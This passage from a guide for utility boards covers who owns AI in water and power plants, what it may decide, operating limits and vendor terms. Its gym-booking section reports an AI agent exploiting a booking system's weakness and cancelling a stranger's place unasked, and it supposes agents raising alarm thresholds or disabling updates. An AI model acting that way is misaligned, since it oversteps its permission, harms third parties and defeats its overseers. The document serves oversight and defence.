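A director can test the inventory during a site visit by choosing three recently replaced pieces of equipment and asking to see their entries. If the whole inventory lists no AI inside purchased equipment, the most likely explanation is that nobody asked the suppliers.

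### Four meanings of "we own it"

A manager who tells the board that the company owns a system may be right and still leave out what the board needs to know. "Own" can mean at least four things, and different people own the Hill Road controllers depending on which meaning is used.

| Meaning | Who it is at Hill Road | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The water company owns the controllers but only licenses the software | Purchase contract and licence |
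| Control of the model and its updates | The vendor | Who can install a new version, and whose consent they need |
| Running it day to day | The operators on shift | Roster and operating procedures |
| Answering for the result | The director of operations | A written appointment that the board has seen |

Control of the model matters much more for safety than legal title, which is relevant to insurance and resale. How much control a firm has depends on how it acquired the system. CISA describes three routes: buying a finished product, building one in house, and paying a vendor to adapt an existing one. Only building in house gives the firm complete control over the design. An adapted product can be the most confusing of the three, because the vendor may know the model while only the firm's engineers know the changes they asked for.

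Several outside companies may also share responsibility for the system. CISA compares this to cloud computing, where the customer and provider each look after part of the system, and tells firms to agree roles with the AI's manufacturer, the OT supplier, and any company that integrates or manages the system. Without that agreement, pressure in the mains could keep falling after a fault at Hill Road while the controller manufacturer blames the installer's settings and the installer blames the latest update.

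A utility can share out the first three kinds of ownership by contract, but not the fourth, because customers and regulators will hold the utility responsible whoever wrote the software. Inside the utility, nobody answers for the result unless someone has been appointed to do so.

### Why one executive needs the power to suspend

An AI system's accountable owner is the executive who answers for its results. A committee can advise that person but is a poor substitute, because it meets monthly, its members can each assume that another has read the test report, and it can't take a phone call overnight.

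An executive owns an AI system in practice only if they can suspend it without someone else's consent. An executive who answers for the system but needs the finance director's approval to stop it will be blamed for a decision that the finance director controls. The power to suspend differs from an operator's override, which cancels what the AI is doing at that moment because something looks wrong. The owner decides whether the AI stays out of use over the following days and months, while the organisation is losing the savings it provided and the vendor insists that the problem is fixed.

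Several details decide whether the power works in practice:

- The written appointment says that the owner can suspend the system first and explain afterwards.
- A named deputy has the same power whenever the owner is away.
- The owner's bonus doesn't depend on the savings the AI produces.
- Nobody below the board or the chief executive can order the system back into service over the owner's objection.

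Naming one person as the system's owner doesn't excuse anyone else. An engineer who skipped a test is still responsible for skipping it, and the board still has to check that the owner is doing the job. But complex systems usually fail through many people's mistakes, and an owner who lacks staff, information or authority may only serve as a scapegoat for the firm.

### Operations head, technology head or AI officer

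There are three obvious candidates for the role.

| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Head of operations | Controls the plant and its staff, knows what a shutdown would do, and already answers for outages | May not understand how a model fails; has output targets that reward leaving it on |
| Head of technology | Understands updates, vendors and cyber security | Usually has no authority over the plant, and may not know if it can run without the AI |
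| Dedicated AI officer | Knows the subject and can apply one standard across the firm | Controls neither the plant nor the budget; other executives may treat AI as no longer their concern |

The head of operations is usually the best owner for AI that affects the physical process. The hardest part of suspending such a system is keeping the service going without it, and only operations can do that. A head of operations can also get help with the models from a colleague, which is easier than giving a head of technology authority over a control room. For AI used only in the office, such as a billing assistant, the head of the department that uses it is the natural owner.

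An AI officer can still be valuable by keeping the inventory, writing common standards and telling the head of operations when a test was inadequate. The head of risk can also challenge the owner, but shouldn't be the owner, because they would then be checking their own decisions. A small utility may have none of these posts, in which case the general manager will own every system and the board should ask someone outside the utility to challenge the technical decisions.

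### Personal accountability in UK finance

British financial regulation offers a working example of the accountable owner. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank, insurer or similar firm has a written Statement of Responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority can take action against a manager if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators don't have to show that the manager personally caused the breach.

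The regime has no separate post for AI, and both regulators have said it doesn't need one. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told a parliamentary committee that senior managers should show that they understand and control the risks in their own areas, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall in practice on the chief operations function, because technology usually reports to it, while the chief risk function manages the firm's risk controls. Directors of a utility can misread the operations title, because "operations" in a bank largely means its systems. The post is closer to a utility's head of technology than to the person who runs its plant.

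If an insurer uses AI to settle claims, the manager in charge of claims may also have to answer for the results. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that this manager could avoid responsibility by pointing to the heads of technology and risk. The same principle is sound for a utility. However, the regime can leave several people answerable for one AI system with nobody clearly in charge of it. A utility's board can avoid this by naming an owner for each system.

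What counts as reasonable steps is also unclear. Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases about older technology that they include thinking carefully about the tool's use, knowing what it depends on, and checking how it was tested and how it performs afterwards. In the firm's example, a manager approves a tool that tested well, after advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the time to reach a decision from a month to two days, and in 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before. In the other 5% it fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but calls the matter arguable under the present rules.

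A board that runs a physical service should settle what it expects of the owner before the system starts. It can write down these expectations, including how many failures, and of what kind, would require suspension. A failure rate that a bank might survive by compensating customers could be intolerable in a system that adds chemicals to drinking water.

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports a complaint from some in the industry that it is unduly burdensome to make managers answer for systems they can't fully understand, and the FCA's reply that it is reasonable to expect understanding from a senior manager. Both sides have a point. The inner workings of some models are opaque even to their makers, but an owner can know what a system is for, where it has failed in tests and how to stop it without being able to explain each output. If the vendor's secrecy prevents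 even that, the sensible course is to keep the system away from anything important.

The regime may soon become clearer and looser. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that on 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on individual accountability for AI by the end of the year. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* sets out plans to cut the number of posts that need the regulators' approval in advance, and to repeal the detailed statutory rules on Statements of Responsibilities so that regulators can set their own. A utility can still copy the documents if the rules change, but it has no equivalent regulator to enforce them, so its own board has to ask whether the named owner took reasonable steps.

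### Robodebt: a question that nobody owned

Public bodies often divide a service between departments, and an important question can get lost between them, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt used automation, not AI. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme described a rigid system of business rules that would stay in place until a person changed them. A more sophisticated system would have had the same failures of ownership.

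The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. This works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the second half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income for six months. Claimants then had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't, the system applied the average automatically, even if they had never received the letter about it.

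The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

The central question was whether the law allowed averaging. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, explains that the Department of Human Services ran the scheme while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the Social Security Act. Human Services decided in 2014 to develop the proposal alone. Social Services sought its own legal advice and was told in November 2014 that the averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The scheme started in July 2015.

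Doubts kept coming up after that but didn't reach anyone who would act on them. Mulgan puts much of the responsibility on the heads of the in-house legal teams, who didn't pass on their own staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who didn't press for an independent opinion. Neilson (2023) recounts in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in September 2017, more than two years into the scheme, lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify the averaging already in use.

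The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) concludes that no one person was "singularly accountable" for the scheme, although 12 current and former officials broke the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Very senior leaders blamed their peers, their superiors and their junior staff, and many said they had been too busy to examine the risks. Of the 12, only the four who still worked in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions.

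The Australian Public Service Commission says that leaders can delegate a function but stay accountable for it, a principle that applies directly to AI. The accountable owner of a model should hand its monitoring to a specialist team, but still has to notice when the team's reports stop arriving. The inquiry also considered that anyone acting temporarily in a senior post takes on its full obligations. A deputy who covers for an AI system's owner therefore needs the same briefing as the owner.

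Divided ownership was only part of the explanation. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 during work on the submission to ministers, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017, according to the Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*. The Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct and sent neither case to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence. Appointing an owner can't stop an official who is prepared to mislead colleagues, but misleading Social Services would have achieved much less if one named person had been required to hold the legal advice before the scheme could start.

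The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which are meant to close this gap. It recommended that new proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point, and that the two agencies be required to share legal advice wherever their work overlaps. A city whose water department runs a treatment works while a central technology department buys its software could adopt the same rule for AI. One official would own the system and would need to have the legal opinion, safety assessment and test results before it went live, whichever department had paid for them.

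### Contract terms that give the owner real control

An owner inside the firm has little power if the vendor controls everything that matters. CISA therefore tells firms to demand certain terms from OT vendors. Its wording is general, so the table adds details that would make each term enforceable.

| Term | A strong version | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI features | The vendor lists every AI feature and its function, and gives notice before an update adds one or turns one on | The product "may include intelligent features" |
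| Component list | A software bill of materials, plus where each model came from and where it runs | A list that leaves out the models |
| Notice of faulty advice | The vendor tells the firm within a fixed number of hours if it learns that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly | Notice of security flaws only |
| Working without the vendor's cloud | The equipment does its basic job with the connection unplugged, and the vendor demonstrates this before the firm pays | It works offline "for a limited period" |
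| Right to disable | The firm can turn off each AI feature itself, at any hour, and keep the warranty and the ordinary functions | The firm must ask the vendor's support desk |

Notice of faulty advice is the easiest of these to overlook, because most technology contracts already require vendors to report vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. A maintenance model that recommends servicing a turbine too late may have no such weakness, so a vendor could discover the error at one customer's plant and have no contractual duty to warn the others.

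For products that run on the vendor's cloud, CISA only suggests asking whether they can work on the firm's premises or without a continuous connection. A board would be wise to insist on one or the other for anything that controls equipment, because otherwise a vendor's outage or a dispute over an unpaid invoice could affect the water supply. If a firm does use cloud services, CISA wants the contract to state who is responsible for the AI's security, who responds to an incident and what the firm may audit.

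The same contract should limit how the vendor uses the firm's operational data. The system should go back for approval after any notice of a model change.

A global manufacturer may refuse to negotiate with a small water company. The company has more bargaining power before it signs, so these terms belong in the tender documents, and several small utilities can tender together. If the manufacturer still refuses, the company can buy a model without the AI feature, or keep the equipment off the internet if it works offline. For equipment already in service, the owner should record which terms are missing and raise them when the contract comes up for renewal.

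### Who could switch it off tonight?

A director can test whether ownership is clear by asking who could switch the system off if something looked wrong at ten o'clock that night, and what that person would do first. The director should ask the head of operations, the head of technology and an operator on shift separately, because in a meeting the others will agree with whoever answers first.

Before anyone filled in the inventory entry for Hill Road, a director who asked who could switch off the AI at night might have heard the following answers. The head of operations thinks the technology department would handle it. The head of technology says the controllers belong to operations and the AI setting is in the vendor's online portal. The vendor's support desk opens at eight in the morning. The operator knows how to cut power to the controller, but that would also stop the pump. Everyone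 has answered honestly, but the company has no way to switch off the AI that night without risking the supply.

"We'd convene the incident team" is a weak answer because it means that no individual has the power to act. "It depends what's wrong" may be fair, but the director should then pick a specific fault and ask again. A name is a good start, but the director should phone that person, who may not know they have this power.

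All three people should describe the same arrangement. The operator on shift can take the AI out of use without asking anyone and keep the pumps running. The operator then calls the accountable owner or the deputy, who decides whether the AI stays off. If the answers differ, the board can appoint an owner that week, without a long review, and give that person a date by which the three answers must match.

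## What the AI may decide

The board should ask for a list of the decisions the AI may take alone, those it may take only with approval, and those it may never take. A manager's statement that the system "supports our operators" is too vague, because it could mean a chart that engineers look at once a week or software that changes a chemical dose while the operator is busy elsewhere.

Management should start the list with the equipment, recording how much authority the AI has over each command it could send and each piece of advice staff would act on. One system will usually need several entries. The AI at Hill Road, the invented pumping station, sets pump speed today, but a later version might also choose which pump to rest. Approval to set pump speed shouldn't cover that choice.

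### Five grades of authority

| Grade | What the AI does | What the operator does | Example at a water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a forecast, reading or warning | Decides what to do, if anything | Forecasts tomorrow's demand |
| Recommends | Proposes a specific action | Carries it out by hand, or doesn't | Suggests a lower chlorine dose |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once approved | Approves or rejects each action | Reroutes water around a burst main |
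| Acts under watch | Acts without asking | Watches and can intervene | Adjusts pump speed during a staffed shift |
| Acts alone | Acts without asking | Reviews the results later | Adjusts pump speed overnight with nobody watching |

Engineers call the third grade "human in the loop" and the fourth "human on the loop".

Recommending an action and acting after approval look similar, but the first demands more attention from the operator. An operator who has to type the new value into the dosing screen has a chance to notice that it is 12 when it should be 1.2. With an approval button, the operator can accept the same mistake in one click.

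The fourth grade applies only if somebody is actually watching the AI. If one operator covers six sites at night, the AI at each site acts unsupervised for most of the shift, even if the procedure requires supervision. A director can check this by asking what other duties the person watching has.

### Four tests for each decision

**Severity** is the worst result that could plausibly follow from a wrong decision. Most wrong decisions do little harm, so the usual result is a poor guide to severity.

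A decision is **reversible** if staff can undo its result in time. For example, they can refill a drained tank by morning, but they can't undo the harm from unsafe water once people have drunk it.

**Speed** is the time between a wrong command and the harm it does. If that time is a few seconds, someone who is only watching can't prevent the harm. Speed can also be a reason not to require approval, since in some emergencies waiting for it causes the damage.

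**Detectability** is whether staff could tell a bad decision from a good one using information that doesn't come from the same AI. This is hard with chlorine because, as Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) explains, the concentration at any point in a water network depends on decisions made earlier and elsewhere. A wrong dose may not show until the water has travelled some distance.

Starting with severity and reversibility is safer than scoring each test from one to five and adding up the results, because a good score for speed could then offset the score for lethal harm. If a wrong decision could do serious harm that nobody can undo, the AI should not act without approval. If the operator also couldn't spot the error, approval is a formality, and the AI should only recommend, with an independent measurement to check its advice against. The AI can decide alone when the results are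 mild, visible and reversible.

Here is part of a list for the same invented company.

| Decision | Worst plausible result | Can staff undo it? | Time before harm | Would staff notice? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump speed at Hill Road, within fixed limits | Low pressure for some homes | Yes, within minutes | Minutes | Yes, from pressure gauges | Acts alone |
| Order of pump repairs | A pump fails early | Partly | Weeks | Yes, at inspection | Recommends |
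| Rerouting water around a burst main | A hospital loses supply | Partly | Minutes | Yes, from flow and pressure | Acts after approval |
| Chlorine dose | Illness across a district | No | Hours | Only with a separate chlorine analyser | Recommends |
| Switching off a chlorine alarm | Illness that nobody traces for days | No | Hours | No | Never |

The list of what the AI may decide should also name what it must never do, including silencing alarms, changing its own limits and disabling protective equipment. These entries are easy to leave out because nobody proposes that an AI should do such things. Any action missing from the list should count as forbidden until someone adds it. The board can then approve the entries where the worst result is serious and leave the rest to the accountable owner.

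### Four modes of oversight

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), by Sharma and Pursiainen of the Arctic University of Norway, offers a similar scheme for critical infrastructure, with four ways of combining AI with human oversight.

| Mode | The person's part | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine running, but the system has preset safety constraints and a fallback | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
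| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady running |
| Human in the loop | Must approve high-impact actions | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Sets the goals, safety limits and points at which to escalate | Crises, large-scale failures and disaster recovery |

The first three modes match the top three grades of authority. "Human in command" differs because somebody has to set an AI system's goals and limits whichever of the other modes it is in. It is also the closest of the four to a board's own job, and a board that starts doing it only in a crisis will be too late.

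Sharma and Pursiainen also match the modes to sectors, but only for mobile machines such as robots and the drones that inspect transmission towers. A water company therefore can't use their list to decide how much authority to give a pump controller. For energy, they suggest a person on or in the loop, and a person in command during large outages. Their advice for transport is similar, with closer control in emergencies. In water and digital infrastructure, a person would supervise routine inspection and approve any intervention that affects safety or continuity of service. In hospitals, a person would approve actions by default. They see little use for robots in banking and finance beyond physical security.

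The paper bases its argument on the EU's AI Act, international standards and research on crises. It reports no experiment, so it can't show that a utility using these modes has fewer accidents. Its most practical suggestion is that a system may need to switch between modes. For example, the AI at Hill Road could set pump speed alone on a normal night but need approval while a main is burst. The list of permitted choices should include what triggers the change.

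### What the security agencies advise

The joint guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partners advises against using language models for safety decisions. It also advises firms to limit other AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process. Where AI rewrites the control logic itself, the guidance calls for points at which a person must step in, triggered by a safety threshold or a different sensor, and for thresholds for going back to a system without AI. Before using AI in these ways, a firm should ask whether an established technology would do the job.

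The agencies are stricter about AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It deals mainly with agents built on language models in office networks, but its intended audience includes critical infrastructure.

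Under the guidance, firms should classify each of an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that wrongly judged an action harmless would also conclude that it needed no approval. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move on to riskier work by itself.

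Firms should extend an agent's independence in stages and withdraw it after failures. Until standards mature, the Australian Signals Directorate wants them to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A board reviewing a proposal could apply this by asking how staff would undo the agent's worst action before asking how much money the agent would save.

Under this advice, an agent could draft work orders from maintenance records for a supervisor to check, but it couldn't disconnect a transformer. Read literally, the advice rules out almost all use of language-model agents to control a plant. A supplier who proposes one should have to explain why the agencies are wrong about that plant.

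### When people are too slow, or make more mistakes

Keeping a person in every decision has drawbacks too. Faults on a power grid can spread faster than anyone can react, which is why Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation there. They also point out that in a crisis, stress and too much information narrow people's attention and worsen their judgement. Restricting AI to advice doesn't solve this, since a steady stream of alerts and suggestions can overwhelm an operator.

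The need for speed is a reason to automate a decision, but not necessarily to give it to AI. Power companies already use protective relays, devices that disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second by fixed rules that engineers can test. Anyone proposing to let AI act alone because people are too slow should therefore explain why fixed rules wouldn't work. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, a grid with many batteries and solar farms can change too much during the day for one set of rules. Even then, the AI could propose new relay settings every hour for an engineer to approve, and the relay could still respond to faults in a fraction of a second.

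The claim that people make more mistakes than the AI needs a comparison on the same task under the same conditions. The comparison should also measure the size of the mistakes. An AI that makes half as many dosing errors as the operators is no improvement if one of its errors is ten times the correct dose. The comparison also provides little evidence about situations that neither the AI nor the operators have faced before. Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to struggle with those too, so a crisis is a poor time to give it more authority than usual.

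### Operating limits

Operating limits are fixed bounds on what the AI can command, enforced by equipment or software that the AI cannot change. At Hill Road, the motor drive might reject any AI command for a speed outside 60% to 90% of the maximum.

The limits have to be outside the model. Developers can train a model to avoid high doses or write the rule into its instructions, but either way the rule works only as long as the model behaves as expected. A vendor's update or an attacker who manipulates the model could weaken it. A separate device that blocks high doses isn't affected by these problems. Under the EU's AI Act, oversight measures for high-risk systems can similarly include built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

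Limits on an AI's commands should cover the range of each command, how fast it can change, and the total change over a day or a shift. Limiting each command alone is not enough, because repeated commands can add up to a large change. An AI that may raise a chlorine dose by no more than 5% every five minutes could double the dose in an hour and a quarter. Boeing's MCAS software did its damage in a similar way, by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

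A director can also ask for the names of the people who can change the limits on what the AI may decide. If the vendor can change both the model and its limits through the same remote login, the limits aren't independent of the AI in any useful sense.

An AI can stay within its limits and still make a wrong decision. A chlorine dose that is safe on most days may be too low after a storm washes dirt into the river. The operator therefore needs a separate measurement of the result, in this case the chlorine in the treated water, and a plan for what to do if the reading is out of range.

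### Google's cooling systems

Google's data centre cooling is one of the best-documented public examples of AI moving from advice to control. The AI system began in 2016 by making recommendations, which staff could accept or ignore. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40% at that stage.

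Two years later, Google let the AI control the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is the company's own account of the system. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards any action it has low confidence in and checks the rest against safety constraints that the operators defined. It then sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out.

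Operators can switch the plant smoothly from AI control back to its conventional rules at any time. The plant also switches back automatically if the AI breaks a safety constraint. Google limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Measured against the plant's past performance, the savings were 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later.

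Direct control saved work for the operators, who had complained that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. It didn't initially save more energy than the recommendations had, although the figures may not be strictly comparable.

### What the trials in two buildings showed

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later, more rigorous test of a similar system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The system uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the results of its own actions. The researchers tested it on the cooling plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the conventional controller, made by the building technology company Trane, ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the first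 two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling.

The AI used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept temperatures and other results within their limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as evidence from two field experiments, which is less than a broad and lasting rollout would provide.

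For a board, the account of the limits is more useful than the savings. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 limits on results, such as the temperature of the water. It worked in four steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings, all within the 59 limits on commands.
2. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 results.
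3. It rejected any combination whose predicted result, plus a margin for how far the networks disagreed, went over a limit.
4. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement.

Suppose the water must stay below 8°C. If the networks predict 7.5°C on average and the margin is 0.3°C, the total is 7.8°C and the AI keeps the combination under consideration. If the margin is 0.7°C, the total is 8.2°C and the AI rejects the combination.

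Limits on the AI's commands are more reliable than limits on results. The AI could always stay within the limits on its commands because it chose those commands itself. It could stay within the limits on results only if its predictions were right, which Luo and colleagues say is impossible to guarantee. Occasional breaches are tolerable in a cooling plant, and the building managers accepted a small number of them. In a waterworks the most important limits are on results, so the company needs equipment that measures the water and acts without relying on the AI's predictions. As one check outside the AI, the buildings' own management system tested each command for safety and could change it before it reached the equipment.

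Writing the limits down was hard because building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance in a form that software could use. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action, and others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. One cooling plant needed 83 limits and many discussions with its managers, so a board should be suspicious if a treatment works has only half a page of limits.

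Directors whose firm buys a system that learns should also ask about experiments and retraining. This AI occasionally experimented on a working plant, choosing an action partly because its effect was uncertain and the AI could learn from the result, though it stayed within its limits. Its developers also retrained it every day, so the model running in the third month differed from the one tested in the first. Both practices may be fine for air conditioning, but for drinking water a board could reasonably forbid experiments and require each new version to be tested before use.

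The team also did not let the AI decide the order in which the cooling machines switched on and off. That order could change only every few weeks, and its effects were too slow for a system designed to act every five minutes. A list of permitted choices should include exclusions like this one.

### Power and water in 2026

Published results from AI that directly controls a power or water plant are hard to find, and recent water projects mostly use AI only to advise operators. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes a 31-month project, led by the engineering firm Stantec, to pilot AI tools with two US utilities, WSSC Water and Prince William Water, at one treatment plant each. The tools are meant to give operators real-time guidance on keeping the process stable and finding faults, so they would inform and recommend. The project is to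 end with a report and a guide for other utilities.

Some suppliers also present advice as the safer product. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* describes software from Usalco, a treatment chemicals company, that lets operators model a dose before they change it. Other suppliers want AI to do more than advise. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* reports the launch, at a 2026 water industry conference, of a product that adjusts a plant's performance and keeps learning while it works alongside the existing controls. In the announcement, the company promises large efficiency gains. A utility should ask to see those gains measured at a plant it can visit, as carefully as Luo and colleagues measured theirs.

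The gap exists partly because nobody can safely experiment on a town's water. Cognizant, a technology company, therefore developed its AI for controlling chlorine in simulation, and reports that the AI beat both the baseline strategies and a standard reinforcement learning method there. A simulation can show that an approach is promising, but it leaves out whatever its designers didn't know about the real pipes. A water company that wants its AI to do more than advise could run it alongside the plant for a year without letting it control anything, and compare what it would have done with what the operators did.

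### How authority grows unnoticed

People at Google decided to move their AI from giving advice to taking control. They announced the change and said in advance that they planned to widen the AI's limits. In a utility, the same changes can happen without anyone deciding on them.

The list of what the AI may decide can become inaccurate when operators accept every recommendation. Suppose the AI makes 300 recommendations in a month and the operators approve them all. The advice may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking it because of automation bias, and directors can't tell which from the approval rate alone. The time operators take is a better clue, since two seconds is too short to review a change to a chemical dose. Whether or not the advice is good, the AI is making decisions that the list assigns to people. The accountable owner should either restore a proper check or openly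 ask for the AI to have a higher grade of authority, with operating limits to match.

Limits on what the AI may do tend to widen over time. An engineer raises the maximum pump speed during a heatwave and nobody lowers it in the autumn. The next year somebody raises it again, from the higher level. Temporary changes should expire automatically, and once a year the owner should compare the current limits with the ones the board or owner originally approved.

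An AI can also gain authority without being changed, when its output is connected to another system. A forecast meant only to inform staff becomes a decision if someone writes a script that turns it into an order for chemicals. The list of permitted choices should therefore record any action each output leads to and whether a person is still involved.

### The gym-booking case

An AI can also reach its goal in a way nobody intended. ABC News reported a small example from Australia on 10 August 2026, although the public account rests on one man's story.

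The man, identified only as Andrew, works for a company that sells AI products. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, he was trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude, and asked it to book a popular gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking software and got around the limit on how far ahead members could book.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked the agent whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the first person's place on the list. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes messages in which the agent told him that this had been a test and that he had moved from fourth to third. He asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't.

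The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to "specification gaming", in which an AI technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The agencies' guidance on agents gives an example closer to a utility's concerns, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart.

Andrew had asked a question, and the agent treated it as permission to act. His request also described a result without saying which means were acceptable. A list of permitted choices names actions instead. The rule "never cancel another member's booking" would have covered this case if something had enforced it, but nothing did. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the website showed members limits that the underlying software didn't enforce,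 and that nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the person who had made the booking.

In a utility, a planner might ask an agent whether a pump repair could happen sooner, and the agent might cancel another crew's repair to make room. An AI told to reduce alarms could raise the thresholds that trigger them. One told to cut a pumping station's electricity bill could let the storage tank fall below the level the fire service needs. Before the board approves a goal for an AI, it can ask the engineers how the AI could most easily meet the target in a way nobody would want, and which operating limit would prevent that.

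## What data and systems the AI can reach

An AI system's access covers what it can read, what it can write to or command, and who else can see the firm's data because of it. Managers often describe only part of this. For example, they may correctly say that a maintenance model is read-only and can't control a pump, but not mention that its vendor holds two years of the plant's readings in another country.

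The list of choices the AI is permitted to make shows which access is excessive. The AI at Hill Road may only set pump speed, so it doesn't need access to chlorine readings, other stations or the engineers' shared drive. The company should remove any such access, even if it has caused no trouble.

### Data that stays useful to an attacker

CISA and its partners ask firms to protect two kinds of plant data. The first is engineering configuration data, which describes how the plant works and includes network diagrams, equipment lists, control logic and safety information. The second is short-lived readings such as voltage, pressure and flow.

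Engineering data stays useful to attackers because plants rarely change. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies in eight other countries, gives the example of knowing that address 1250 on a network is a circuit breaker. Such facts are unlikely to change within five years and may hold for 20 or more. A firm can replace a stolen password in minutes, but rearranging a substation because its diagrams were stolen would be expensive. An attacker who has the diagrams can also write malicious software for that plant and test it elsewhere before attacking.

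Attackers often don't need to enter a plant's network to get drawings and other information about it, because copies sit in emails, on consultants' laptops and in the corporate document system. An AI assistant can easily add another copy. It answers questions about the plant better when it has more drawings, so engineers have a good reason to upload them all. The resulting collection would help an attacker a great deal. CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside company. If engineers need help with drawings, the firm can run the assistant inside a store that it protects as strictly as the plant itself. It can also put a decoy file there that raises an alert when anyone opens it.

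A single pressure reading reveals almost nothing, but a long series can show when a factory runs or when a household is away. A model trained on the series can preserve those patterns after the firm has deleted the readings. Suppose a vendor trains a demand model on two years of flow data from Hill Road, where a factory draws a lot of water at three o'clock every weekday morning. The model's internal settings now reflect that pattern, even though it doesn't store the readings themselves, and anyone who can request a forecast can see the three o'clock peak. A vendor's promise to delete the data when the contract ends is therefore incomplete unless it also covers models trained on that data.

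### Four ways to connect an AI to a plant

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre led the work on *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the most detailed official guide to these connections. It presents its advice as goals, not minimum requirements, and accepts that firms with limited money will have to choose where to start. A director should be able to recognise four arrangements.

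| Connection | What it permits | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy pushed out: the plant sends readings to a second database, and the AI reads that | Forecasts and maintenance advice | The AI reaching into the plant to fetch data | A second database to run and protect; some delay |
| One-way transfer: hardware lets data out and nothing in | The same, for plants at higher risk | Any traffic into the plant over that link, even after a configuration mistake | Special equipment; no commands or remote repairs over the link |
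| Brokered connection: outsiders connect to a gateway, which relays approved traffic | Vendor support, updates and, if the firm allows them, commands | Direct contact between outsiders and equipment | A gateway that needs constant updating; staff to approve sessions |
| Standing inbound access: an outside system can enter at any time | Continuous control and support from outside | Very little | Little at first; later, a permanent target and a plant that is harder to isolate |

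**Sending copies of data out of the plant** is enough for most forecasting and maintenance. In the NCSC's design, the plant copies its archive of readings to a second archive in a demilitarised zone, a buffer network between the plant and the office. Office systems and AI query only the copy. The plant starts the transfer, so it doesn't need to accept connections from outside.

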